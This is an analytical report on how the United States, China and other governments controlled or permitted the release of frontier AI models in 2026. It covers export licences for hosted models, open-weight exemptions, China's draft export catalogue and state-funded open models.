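On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos for the general public with safeguards against hacking. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested the model and approved its release, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it now needed a licence to give Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national anywhere, including the company's own foreign employees. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties.

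Anthropic shut out all users because it could not check their nationalities in the time allowed, which the note on Mondaq puts at 90 minutes. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the letter did not order a general shutdown.

Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Those came from officials and the press. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that Amazon and other companies had warned that users could bypass the models' safeguards. Officials also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

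Anthropic replied that the bypass had found only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic's position in an open letter, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. If Anthropic was right, the restriction denied rivals very little.

Officials also blamed Anthropic's conduct. According to the Greek news site Newsbomb, one official told Axios that the government had first tried to persuade Anthropic to hold the models back, and that the models should stay locked until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within weeks. A senior official quoted in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) said that Anthropic's reaction to the government's concerns had led to the controls.

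Retaliation may have played a part. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government then put the company on a national security blacklist and told federal agencies to stop using its products. A court suspended parts of these measures in March. The dispute may have made officials less patient, but it cannot explain everything, because two weeks later the government also asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its new model.

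### A new use of export law

Lutnick relied on two legal powers, according to an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq (2026). The first, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The second, under a separate regulation, lets the department require a licence if it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

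To use either power against a hosted model, the department had to treat access to the model as an export. But in three opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had told companies that letting a foreigner use remote software was not an export if they transferred no code or technology. The letter also went beyond the 2025 rule, which covered only weights, by applying to the models themselves.

The department had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). That support suggests officials doubted they already had the power. The bill had not become law by mid-November 2026 and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new session in January. But in its November rule on chips, the department again treated remote access as something it can control, so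 the June letter no longer looks like an isolated experiment.

The letter's worldwide scope is also hard to justify. The regulation on military intelligence names particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner, including citizens of close allies. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter. The department withdrew the requirement within weeks, so the courts may never settle the question, just as they never settled the dispute over the *Progressive* article on the hydrogen bomb.

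### How access returned

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and government agencies, including their foreign employees. He wrote that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards for its releases. His letter did not mention the weaker model, Fable 5, which the public was still waiting for. Officials thus restored access to the stronger model first, for users they had approved by name.

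Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the department lifted the limits on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 came back the next day with more safeguards. According to the National Law Review, Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American institutions in the second half of July. Since the licence requirement had ended, this limit probably came from Anthropic's own caution or an informal understanding with officials. It is therefore weak evidence of what the state would have ordered.

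OpenAI's GPT-5.6 followed a similar course, but without a letter. On 26 June the company launched it only for a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI had planned an open launch but changed the plan at the government's request. By "open" he meant available to customers, since OpenAI was keeping the weights. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, so the request delayed general access by about two weeks.

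OpenAI could in principle have refused, but it had just seen the government force Anthropic to withdraw two models. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that this threat made the system "voluntary" in name only. The Center often criticises Trump, but the sequence of events supports Conner's argument. He warns that a president could use such a system to favour one company or political party over another.

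Conner accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. He wants Congress to grant that power temporarily, with public disclosure and court review. He cites two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to regulate the field.

Allied governments objected to their dependence on Washington. At a summit in June, French President Emmanuel Macron warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, it would damage American AI companies as well as their foreign customers. RUSI expects the episode to make other countries rely more on open-weight models. That shift is a drawback of restricting hosted access, and it would partly benefit China.

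The launches of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 are among the clearest examples of permitted release in AI. Officials examined both models, showed they were willing to intervene, and then let the companies sell access worldwide. Neither case required officials to decide whether to allow publication.

### An exemption for open weights

The executive order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary testing framework. They reportedly finished it in early August but did not publish it. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three unnamed people who said the framework covers the leading products of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but not open-weight models. Reuters later reported that officials had told developers the same thing over the summer.

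Neither report limits the exemption to American models. That may make little practical difference, because Chinese developers would have little reason to volunteer their models for NSA testing. The framework's secrecy matters more, because outsiders cannot check whether the exemption ends once an open model becomes capable enough.

The exemption seems backward. Nobody can recall published weights, so testing before release is much more valuable for an open model than for a closed one.

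### Huang, Amodei and the White House

Open-weight developers had powerful supporters. On 24 July more than 200 companies and organisations signed the industry letter mentioned earlier, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories include Nvidia, Google, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. They concede that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as attackers' models, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

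The signatories asked the government to widen access to computing power, invest in shared training data and avoid "premature restrictions". They also defended distillation as a normal way to improve models and said targeted laws should deal with unlawful copying.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, became one of the campaign's leading voices in Washington. Nvidia benefits from open-weight models because they create demand for its chips beyond a handful of large developers, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objected that sufficiently capable open models could help people use public information to develop biological weapons. He also has a commercial interest, because Anthropic sells access to closed models. OpenAI's executives have expressed scepticism about open weights,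 but the company signed the letter and publishes some weights itself.

The industry letter's argument is stronger against the fear of hacking than against Amodei's concern about engineered viruses. A company can use an open model to find and repair the same software flaws that an attacker would exploit, but there is no similarly quick fix for an engineered virus.

The White House sided with Huang. He resigned in November, and Nvidia's board announced his return on the 23rd. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Trump and Vice-President J.D. Vance had intervened with the board, partly because they saw Huang as a protector of American open-weight models. The next day a White House official told Reuters that the administration's "clear and long-standing policy has been strong support" for such models.

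The government's support for open models does not extend to Chinese ones. According to The Straits Times, the administration is considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. In mid-November, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, two Republican committee chairs in the House of Representatives, called for a ban on Chinese open-weight models in federal agencies and among government contractors, and for more computing power for American companies that develop open models. These measures would limit who uses Chinese models in the United States but could not stop Chinese developers from publishing them.

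### Why control closed models and exempt open ones?

The simplest explanation for the exemption is that open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones, so an official worried about hacking would start with Mythos. But this explains why officials did not worry about open models in summer 2026 better than it explains a blanket exemption. The executive order already has a capability threshold, and a weak open model would fall below it and escape testing anyway. The exemption therefore matters only for open models strong enough to be dangerous.

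The gap may also close soon. If open models stay four to eight months behind, one of them would match Mythos Preview between August and December 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute, however, cautioned against extending its estimates to that model. If capability were the main reason, officials should have begun attaching conditions to their support as this date approached. The White House statement of 24 November, at least as Reuters quoted it, contained no conditions.

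Rivalry with China better explains the support for American open models. Chinese developers dominate open-weight AI, and American businesses use Chinese models because they are cheap. This gives the American government reason to favour something like the strategy described earlier of selling this year's model while publishing last year's. Rivalry also fits the proposals to discourage the use of Chinese models.

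Rivalry explains the June letter less well. Lutnick cited the danger from Chinese and Russian military intelligence, but he also cut off Canada and France, which gave foreign customers a reason to turn to Chinese models. Rivalry also doesn't explain why the exemption has no known upper limit, since Chinese forces could download a powerful American open model as easily as anyone else.

Some of the evidence of commercial pressure is strong. Executives objected to the 90-day review, and the White House cut it to 30 days. Reports of the open-weight exemption appeared 12 days after the industry letter, though officials may have decided on it before the letter. The president intervened on behalf of the campaign's best-known advocate. But companies with closed models also have money and influence, and the government still disrupted launches by both Anthropic and OpenAI. Commercial pressure seems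 to have affected the details of the policy more than the decision to act.

Export law's exception for published material, described earlier, also helps explain why Lutnick's letter went to a closed developer. It does not explain the August exemption, because officials need no legal power to run a voluntary test and could have invited open-weight developers to take part.

Rivalry with China is therefore the best single explanation for the support, and the capability gap made that support seem safe. The two reasons would conflict if an American company proposed to publish a model as good at hacking as Mythos. As of December 2026, no American company is known to have proposed this, so the government has not yet had to choose between them.

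## What China has done about AI models

For years the Chinese government let its companies publish strong AI models without controlling the weights. In October 2026 two ministries proposed requiring a licence to export the core technology of the most advanced models, but said they would grant it automatically to developers who publish their models. The proposal was still a draft in early December.

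### What China gained from open models

American developers had a lead to protect, while their Chinese rivals had to win over foreign customers who had little reason to trust them. According to ChinaTalk (2026), Chinese companies that published their models' weights gave up revenue but gained trust, brand recognition and users around the world. A foreign business can also use an open model without sending its data to a Chinese provider.

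Open weights also push prices down, because any hosting company can run the same file and undercut the others. The News' *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* reports that some American companies have switched to Chinese models to save money. Reuters' *Beijing weighs curbs on overseas access to China's advanced AI models* says that cutting off access could raise costs for many businesses. Neither report shows that American developers have lowered their own prices in response, though a cheap alternative makes it harder to raise them.

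The Chinese state also benefits from open-source AI. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian think tank ASPI, describes it as a key part of the leadership's strategy, which includes supplying cheap AI to developing countries. Because China was behind the United States in AI, it also had less to lose from giving its models away.

The government could have stopped these releases by adding model weights to the Commerce Ministry's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. The ministry has regularly revised the catalogue since 2001. In 2020 it added algorithms after the first Trump administration threatened to ban the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business. It did not add model weights, so the releases that followed count as permitted.

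### The talks that Reuters disclosed in July

Reuters reported on 7 July 2026 that the Commerce Ministry had been talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI for about a month about limiting foreign access. The state planning agency also took part. Reuters relied on three unnamed people, and neither the ministry nor the companies responded to its questions.

Two of them said the talks covered both closed and more open models, and that any limits might apply only to future models. Officials also discussed treating leaks of AI technology as a national security offence and restricting who could invest in Chinese AI start-ups.

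Two weeks later the Financial Times described similar consultations. Officials had asked companies about limiting downloads of model weights by foreign users, according to *China considers tighter export controls on AI models and chips* (Reuters, 2026), though Reuters could not verify the newspaper's account. An effective limit would have ended open publication.

One reason for the talks was fear of American AI. Two of Reuters' sources said officials worried that Washington would use Anthropic's Mythos to find flaws in Chinese software. That fear explains why China might want a similar model, but it doesn't explain as clearly why China would keep its own models from foreigners. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, gave The News a more direct reason to withhold them: some Chinese models will eventually become dangerous themselves.

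Another reason was fear of losing Chinese technology to foreign buyers. In April the planning agency had ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a company with Chinese founders that makes AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). In June the government tightened its oversight of foreign deals involving Chinese technology and data.

Chinese legal experts had already proposed controls on open models at a meeting in May. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice, while more advanced technology would go through a security review. The government would bar the most sensitive frontier models from public release or restrict them to domestic use. An official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary, but the proposal had no legal force.

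### Kimi K3 comes out anyway

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 during these discussions. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* presented it as the first open model of its size. Reuters' *China's Moonshot launches world's largest open AI model, nears US rivals* (2026) reports that, among independent testers, Arena.ai ranked it first for building web interfaces and Vals AI ranked it second overall, behind Anthropic's Fable 5.

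The Chinese technology news outlet 36氪 reported in *Kimi K3正式开源，3万亿模型权重全球开放* (2026) that Kimi K3's weights went online on 28 July. This was three weeks after Reuters disclosed the talks and one week after the Financial Times mentioned limits on downloads.

Kimi K3 is the clearest Chinese case of a permitted release near the frontier. The Commerce Ministry was already considering restrictions, and Moonshot had announced the model 12 days before publishing the file, so officials had time to object. But nobody has reported that they formally approved the release. They may have wanted to finish a general rule before dealing with individual models, especially if the rule would cover only future models.

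### What Announcement 48 proposes

On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, which proposes 40 additions to the export catalogue. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. The proposal would ban the export of 14 of the 40 technologies and require a licence for the other 26. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) counts six of the AI technologies as prohibited and 17 as restricted.

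The prohibited AI items are mostly technologies that officials associate with attacks on the state or with its most sensitive data. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), they cover:

- AI that writes malicious code, changes it to escape detection and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems
- large models trained on "core data" and offered as services
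- high-performance agents used in critical infrastructure, defence or core government work
- highly accurate systems for detecting faked content, when used to address risks from Chinese data crossing the border.

Core data is a legal category for information whose leak could seriously threaten areas such as political security or the economy.

The restricted AI items are broader and more commercial. They include the core technology of leading models, AI tools for finding software flaws, advanced agents, the design of AI and memory chips, and methods for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips. They also include accurate translation systems for Chinese and the country's minority languages.

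Models trained on "important data", a less sensitive category than core data, would also need a licence, even if the data itself never left China. A model would be exempt from this item if the important data were already legally public. It would also be exempt if important data made up no more than 0.1 per cent of its training data and the developer met further conditions, such as preventing the model from reproducing the data in its answers.

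The promised automatic licences apply only to restricted items, not prohibited ones, so the ban on malicious-code technology could matter more for open models than the licence for large models. If officials decided that the ban covered a general-purpose model with hacking skills like those of Mythos, the developer could not legally publish the weights.

### Three ways to cross the threshold

The licence requirement for leading models covers weights, source code, architecture and methods for training a model or running it faster. It also covers important checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. A model would need to meet only one of three tests:

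1. Its developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train it.
2. It has at least two trillion parameters.
3. It ranks in the world's top ten at the time of export.

The first threshold is the same as the one in the Biden administration's rule on closed weights. According to ChinaTalk, which cites Epoch AI's estimates, no released Chinese model had reached it by 20 October. The largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, a fifth of the threshold.

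The number of parameters is a better guide to the leading Chinese models than the amount of calculation, because many of them use only a small part of the network for each piece of text. For example, a model with two trillion parameters that uses 5 per cent of them at a time does roughly as much calculation per word as an ordinary model with 100 billion, so the calculation test can make it look weaker than it is. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models above two trillion parameters since mid-2024, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. A developer could build a model slightly below the parameter limit to avoid it, but The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Alibaba plans models with five to ten trillion.

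The ranking test is the broadest and the hardest to predict. Officials could use rankings from major testing organisations or industry platforms, in China or abroad, but the draft does not name any. The rankings could measure overall performance, a specialised skill, worldwide use, safety or training efficiency. A model could need a licence because it was popular or unusually safe, even if many other models were much more capable. It could also stop needing one as newer models ranked above it.

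The table applies the three tests to models that Chinese companies have already published, as if each were still unpublished.

| Test | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ calculations | Below | Below | Below, at about 5.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Two trillion parameters | Above, at 2.8 trillion | Below | Below |
| Global top ten | Yes, at its launch | Yes, by use on OpenRouter | Unlikely by October |
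| Licence needed? | Yes | Probably | Probably not |

DeepSeek V4.1-Flash is the borderline case. Colville reports that it was the most used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models. The draft does not mention OpenRouter, but the state news outlets Xinhua and People's Daily use OpenRouter's rankings to measure how popular Chinese models are abroad, so officials might accept the rankings.

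Kimi K2.5 appears to fall below all three thresholds. It used about 6 per cent of the number of calculations set by the first threshold, and Moonshot has since released two newer flagship models, so it is unlikely to rank in the top ten. It could still need a licence under another item, for instance if Moonshot trained it on important data.

### What the draft leaves out

The developers of these three models would not need a licence for the weights now, because the draft excludes technology already public through open-source release or academic papers. Moonshot would still need one to send a foreign partner any unpublished training methods for Kimi K3.

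The exclusion for public technology gives companies a reason to publish before the rules become final. Four days after the announcement, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, software that runs AI models more efficiently. Colville thinks DeepInfer might have needed a licence under the proposed rules, because it speeds up a model that ranks first in usage. ChinaTalk raises the question of whether officials had agreed to the release beforehand.

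Officials would also leave hosted access alone. In a question-and-answer statement reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the Commerce Ministry explained that the main question is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. The result therefore depends on how a company delivers its model:

| How foreigners get a restricted model | Proposed treatment |
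|---|---|
| API, app, website or other online service | No export licence |
| Lightweight version on the user's own device | No export licence |
| Provider's own data centre abroad | Licence, which may be automatic |
| Weights sent to a foreign customer | Licence |
| First publication of the weights | Automatic licence |

The last row is compatible with the exclusion for public technology because the two would apply at different times. A new model is not yet public, so its developer would need the automatic licence to publish it. Once the model was online, the exclusion would apply and nobody would need a licence to send it abroad.

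The ministry said companies with automatic licences could generally export as soon as they reported the export. They could also use these licences to do joint research abroad, work on international standards and have their chips made in foreign factories.

These proposals are nearly the opposite of American export law, which gives officials more power over hosted access than over publication. On paper, Beijing would control publication, which is permanent, and would not restrict hosted access, which can be withdrawn later.

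### The duty already in force

The licence requirements are only proposals, but one part of Announcement 48 took effect on the day it came out. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, companies must register with the Commerce Ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies, and must also register exports that they have started but not finished. The duty applies when a company:

- transfers ownership of the technology abroad
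- licenses technology in China for use abroad
- comes under foreign ownership or control, if it owns such technology
- exports in any other way that the ministry later specifies.

The third trigger would cover deals like Meta's purchase of Manus. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with a temporary registration duty and suggests that Beijing is collecting data to help it decide what to license.

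It is less clear whether a company must register before publishing weights. An open licence allows people abroad to use the technology, which seems to meet the second trigger. The registration form also includes a question about exports made without a contract, and ChinaTalk thinks this may refer to open-source releases. Akin considers the scope of the duty to register unsettled.

On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, said that the Chinese AI developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and the procedures for open-source release and overseas use. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) quotes the account as saying companies could continue selling their products "as usual".

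Registering an export is different from getting a licence for it, though several headlines described the registrations as approval. Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) says the post did not identify any model versions, destination countries or individual authorisations. The evidence for MiniMax is better because the company confirmed its registration. MiniMax said it had registered some recent and forthcoming models for open release and overseas licensing, according to *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* in the Singapore newspaper Zaobao.

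Investors seem to have expected worse. The Chinese-language newspaper 世界新聞網 reported in *中國兩大AI模型完成登記 開放海外授權* that on 23 October MiniMax's shares rose by nearly 17 per cent and those of Z.AI, which the post had not mentioned, by more than 8 per cent.

The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. On 3 December, *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, still described the changes as a proposal, and no final catalogue had appeared by 4 December. A separate rule on exports of robots, their parts and their software takes effect on 29 December, but it does not settle how China will treat general-purpose AI models.

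### Extra paperwork, or a way to close the frontier?

Colville asks whether the new system will be more than extra paperwork. The promise of automatic licences suggests that it may not be, and two companies completed registration within a week. The ministries also seem to have listened to the industry. *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記*, a report on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, says that work on the revision began in the first half of 2026. It cites two Beijing lawyers who compared the announcement with a draft from a few months earlier and found that officials had adopted several of the companies' suggestions.

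The result is much milder than the limits on downloads that officials reportedly discussed in July, or the ban on releasing the most sensitive models that the legal experts suggested in May. Colville concludes that the priority seems to be monitoring exports rather than obstructing them. That would also fit China's interests, since under a ban its companies would lose the foreign users they have won by publishing their models.

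But if officials wanted only information, they could have kept just the registration duty. A licence, even an automatic one, gives them a procedure they can later slow down or tighten. Colville notes that China has no established process for automatic licences on technology exports. For imported goods, such licences usually take ten working days. He also recalls that in 2025 the ministry badly disrupted the world's supply of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, by processing ordinary export licences slowly. Since the proposed AI rules are broad and vague, officials could use them to delay or block the release of almost any leading open model.

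Some Chinese commentary supports this reading. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, cites analysts who see the catalogue as a way to keep core technology from leaving the country, although they expect legal exports to continue. *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), a commentary on the Hong Kong news site HK01, argues that China now leads in several fields and is protecting its strategic assets, which also gives it bargaining power against American chip restrictions. Neither article is a statement of policy, but both describe behaviour one would expect from a country that is becoming less of a follower.

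The two readings differ mainly on what officials will do later, since a government can build a system for closing its best models and not use it for years. For now the evidence favours the milder reading. Officials allowed the release of Kimi K3 while they were considering restrictions, and no company is known to have faced a refusal or a long delay under the new registration system. But the system is only weeks old, and the automatic licences do not exist yet.

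The day after the comment period closed, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights. The timing doesn't establish why, because the company also had commercial reasons to withhold them.

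## AI models that governments built or paid for

Officials in the United States and China have mostly had to decide what to do about models that private companies own. Governments elsewhere have built models in public institutes or paid companies and universities to build them, so their choices are the most direct evidence of whether governments release models voluntarily. Most of these governments published the weights, but none of the published models appears to have been the world's best when it came out.

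### How many state-backed models are open

CNAS keeps an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, an article by a co-author of the index in the newsletter Consensus Drift, examines the 50 language-model projects in the index as of January 2026.

| Weights | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published under a permissive licence | 26 | 52% |
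| Published with restrictions, such as a ban on commercial use | 11 | 22% |
| Announced as open but not yet published | 6 | 12% |
| Closed | 3 | 6% |
| Unclear | 4 | 8% |

The article's headline figure of 86 per cent includes the six models that nobody could download yet. Without them, the share is 74 per cent.

Many of these releases gave away little. Of the 40 projects whose builders disclosed their method, 23 at least partly adapted an existing open-weight model, most often Meta's Llama. A government that trains Llama further on its national language and publishes the result gives away only the extra training, because Llama was already public. Lawfare puts the funding for TAIDE, Taiwan's adaptation of Llama, at $7.4 million.

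Governments also don't always own the models they back. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* defines sovereign AI to include any project with substantial public investment and an explicit link to national interests, so it covers some models that a company or university owned and chose to publish.

### From BLOOM to Apertus

The table lists the best-documented models. Apache 2.0 is a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute a model, including for profit.

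| State | Model | Date | Public support | Weights | Distance from the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | BLOOM | July 2022 | Time on a state supercomputer | Published, with limits on use | As large as OpenAI's GPT-3, two years later |
| UAE | Falcon 40B | May 2023 | State institute, cost undisclosed | Published, Apache 2.0 | Ahead of other open models, behind closed ones |
| Singapore | SEA-LION | From late 2023 | Government programme | Published, terms vary by version | Recent versions adapt foreign models |
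| UAE | Falcon 2 11B | May 2024 | State institute | Published, institute's own licence | 33rd of 61 tracked models |
| Switzerland | Apertus | September 2025 | Public universities and supercomputer | Published, Apache 2.0 | Well behind |
| South Korea | A.X K1 | December 2025 | Grants to a group led by SK Telecom | Published, Apache 2.0 | Best Korean model about 19 index points behind |
| South Korea | Motif 3 | 2026 | State-supplied chips | Published | 16 index points behind |
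| United States | Genesis-Science-1 | Announced July 2026 | Energy Department data and experts | Promised | Unknown |
| United States | Tuned versions of commercial models | By April 2026 | Energy Department | Withheld | Based on leading models |

The French state had only a small part in BLOOM. Hugging Face and other organisations trained the model on Jean Zay, a government-owned supercomputer near Paris, according to CNAS (2024). The state supplied computing time, and the researchers decided how to release the model. In 2024 the government spent about $44 million on new AI chips for Jean Zay, which researchers, start-ups and companies can use.

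The Falcon models are a clearer case of voluntary release, because their developer, the Technology Innovation Institute, belongs to a research council of the Abu Dhabi government. Reuters' *Abu Dhabi makes its Falcon 40B AI model open source* (2023) reported that the council was opening the model for research and commercial use. According to *Falcon Ascends*, the model then overtook Meta's LLaMA at the top of Hugging Face's leaderboard for open models. That leaderboard did not include closed models such as GPT-4, which OpenAI had launched two months earlier.

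Later Falcon models lost even that lead. Falcon 2 11B, released in May 2024, scored 110 on Epoch AI's capability index, while an open model that Meta had released three weeks earlier scored 116 (Epoch AI's *Falcon 2 11B*). TII has continued to publish models, many of them small. It released Falcon-H1-34B under its own licence, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Falcon*. In January 2026 it announced the openly available Falcon H1R, with only seven billion parameters (Aletihad's *Technology Innovation Institute announces release of Falcon H1R 7B AI model* (2026)). Another project from the UAE, K2-Think, was built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5.

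Singapore's national AI programme, which produced SEA-LION, has also turned to Chinese models and now builds on Qwen, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*. Switzerland trained Apertus from scratch, but the larger version has 70 billion parameters, a fortieth as many as Kimi K3.

### South Korea's competition

Among the states in the table that have published models, South Korea has come closest to the frontier. In June 2025 its science ministry started a competition in which companies build large models with public support, and teams drop out after each round. The goal is to reach about 95 per cent of the performance of the world's best systems, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks*.

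By August 2026 four teams remained. Their best model, Motif 3, scored 47 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and ranked about sixth among the world's open-weight models, according to OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로*. It was 16 points behind the leading model, so its score was about 75 per cent of the leader's. The gap had been 19 points at the competition's first evaluation.

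*LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that the ministry then eliminated Motif's team despite these results. Benchmarks counted for only 40 of the 100 points, and experts and users awarded the rest. Officials wanted models that Korean industry and public services could use, which is a different aim from gaining a lead over other states.

Vice-Minister Ryu Je-myung said in October, while defending a request for a much larger budget, that the gap with the frontier had widened since Anthropic announced Mythos in April.

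### Reasons to own a model and reasons to publish it

Many of the reasons governments give for these projects explain why they want their own model but not why they publish it. The developers of A.X K1 wanted to "reduce reliance on foreign proprietary models". Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo on a June 2026 workshop, says the American restriction on Anthropic's Fable 5 strengthened fears of a US "kill switch". A government that has the weights on its own computers is safe from that switch whether or not it publishes them.

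The same is true of local languages. TII launched an Arabic version of Falcon in January 2026 and claimed it led an Arabic leaderboard (MEA Tech Watch's *Abu Dhabi’s TII Launches Falcon-H1 Arabic* (2026)). A state could offer such a model as a hosted service without releasing its weights.

Publishing a model helps when a government wants many organisations to adapt it without asking permission. The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus to translate confidential documents, and CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) says the fine-tuned model translates them better than Meta's Llama Scout. Because the canton had its own copy, it did not have to send those documents to a foreign provider.

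Governments also publish models to support research and gain prestige. CXO Insight ME's *UAE's Technology Innovation Institute Launches Open-Source "Falcon 40B"* (2023) presented the release as a way to increase TII's international influence and give researchers and small firms access. Hugging Face reportedly praised South Korea's competition as exemplary government open-source policy and offered to promote it jointly. A state whose model trails the frontier can gain this attention while giving up little strategic advantage.

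### Models that governments keep to themselves

As far as is publicly known, defence and intelligence agencies mostly use adapted commercial models. In 2024 Microsoft said it had set up OpenAI's GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies on a network cut off from the internet. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies that handle classified information.

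These models would probably stay closed even if they gave the state no advantage. The company owns the weights, so the government may have no right to publish them. A model trained on secret documents could also reveal their contents in its answers. Closed government versions are therefore weaker evidence than they first appear that states keep valuable models to themselves.

Two of the three closed projects in the January 2026 count were for administrative work. Oman built Moein for internal government use, and Vietnam ran a pilot with the telecommunications company Viettel. The third, Brazil's SoberanIA, was closed at launch. The count misses any models that governments have kept secret.

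### The Genesis Mission

The US Energy Department is keeping some models closed while planning to publish another. President Trump launched its Genesis Mission in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) required the department to provide supercomputers and secure cloud systems that can train large models. A week later the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, asked for information on "transformational AI capabilities for national security", according to AIP, a physics organisation.

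The U.S. Department of Energy's April 2026 fact sheet *Genesis Mission Models Team* says the programme is delivering frontier reasoning models tuned for the department and the NNSA. The programme's AI agents build on the best models from American industry, and staff catalogue all models and agents in a secure repository. The fact sheet does not name the tuned models or mention any plan to publish them.

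Outside researchers get hosted access instead. At a July demonstration, the U.S. Department of Energy showed how participating institutions could choose a frontier model and start using it through an online gateway (FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*). The Genesis Mission had 297 projects by the end of its first year, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

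The department plans to publish Genesis-Science-1, a model meant for scientific computing work such as updating old code and running simulations. Arcee AI (2026), the American company developing the model, says that it will find the computing power and do the training. National laboratories will supply data, tasks and expert judgement, but the department has to clear their material for release before it enters the project. This screening reduces the risk that the finished weights contain secrets.

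The U.S. Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* says that laboratories may need to run a model on their own systems, keep one version for years and avoid depending on an outside API. The department could meet those needs without releasing the model's weights publicly. It gave a better argument for publication when it invited outsiders to contribute data and models, saying that shared weights would bring researchers together around common tools (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026).

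There was no sign by early December that Genesis-Science-1 had been released. In October the department published Genesis Agent Skills, a free package that contains guidance and workflows for AI coding tools but no model. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Releases Genesis Agent Skills for AI-Driven Research* (2026) describes it as the first set of resources from the partnership of laboratories, companies and universities that develops the mission's models.

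Genesis-Science-1 would still be a significant precedent, because an American department would have sponsored a model intended for publication from the start. But Arcee's business is publishing open-weight models, and its largest previous model, Trinity Large, has 400 billion parameters. Nobody has claimed that the new model will match the closed models in the department's repository.

### Has any government published a leading model?

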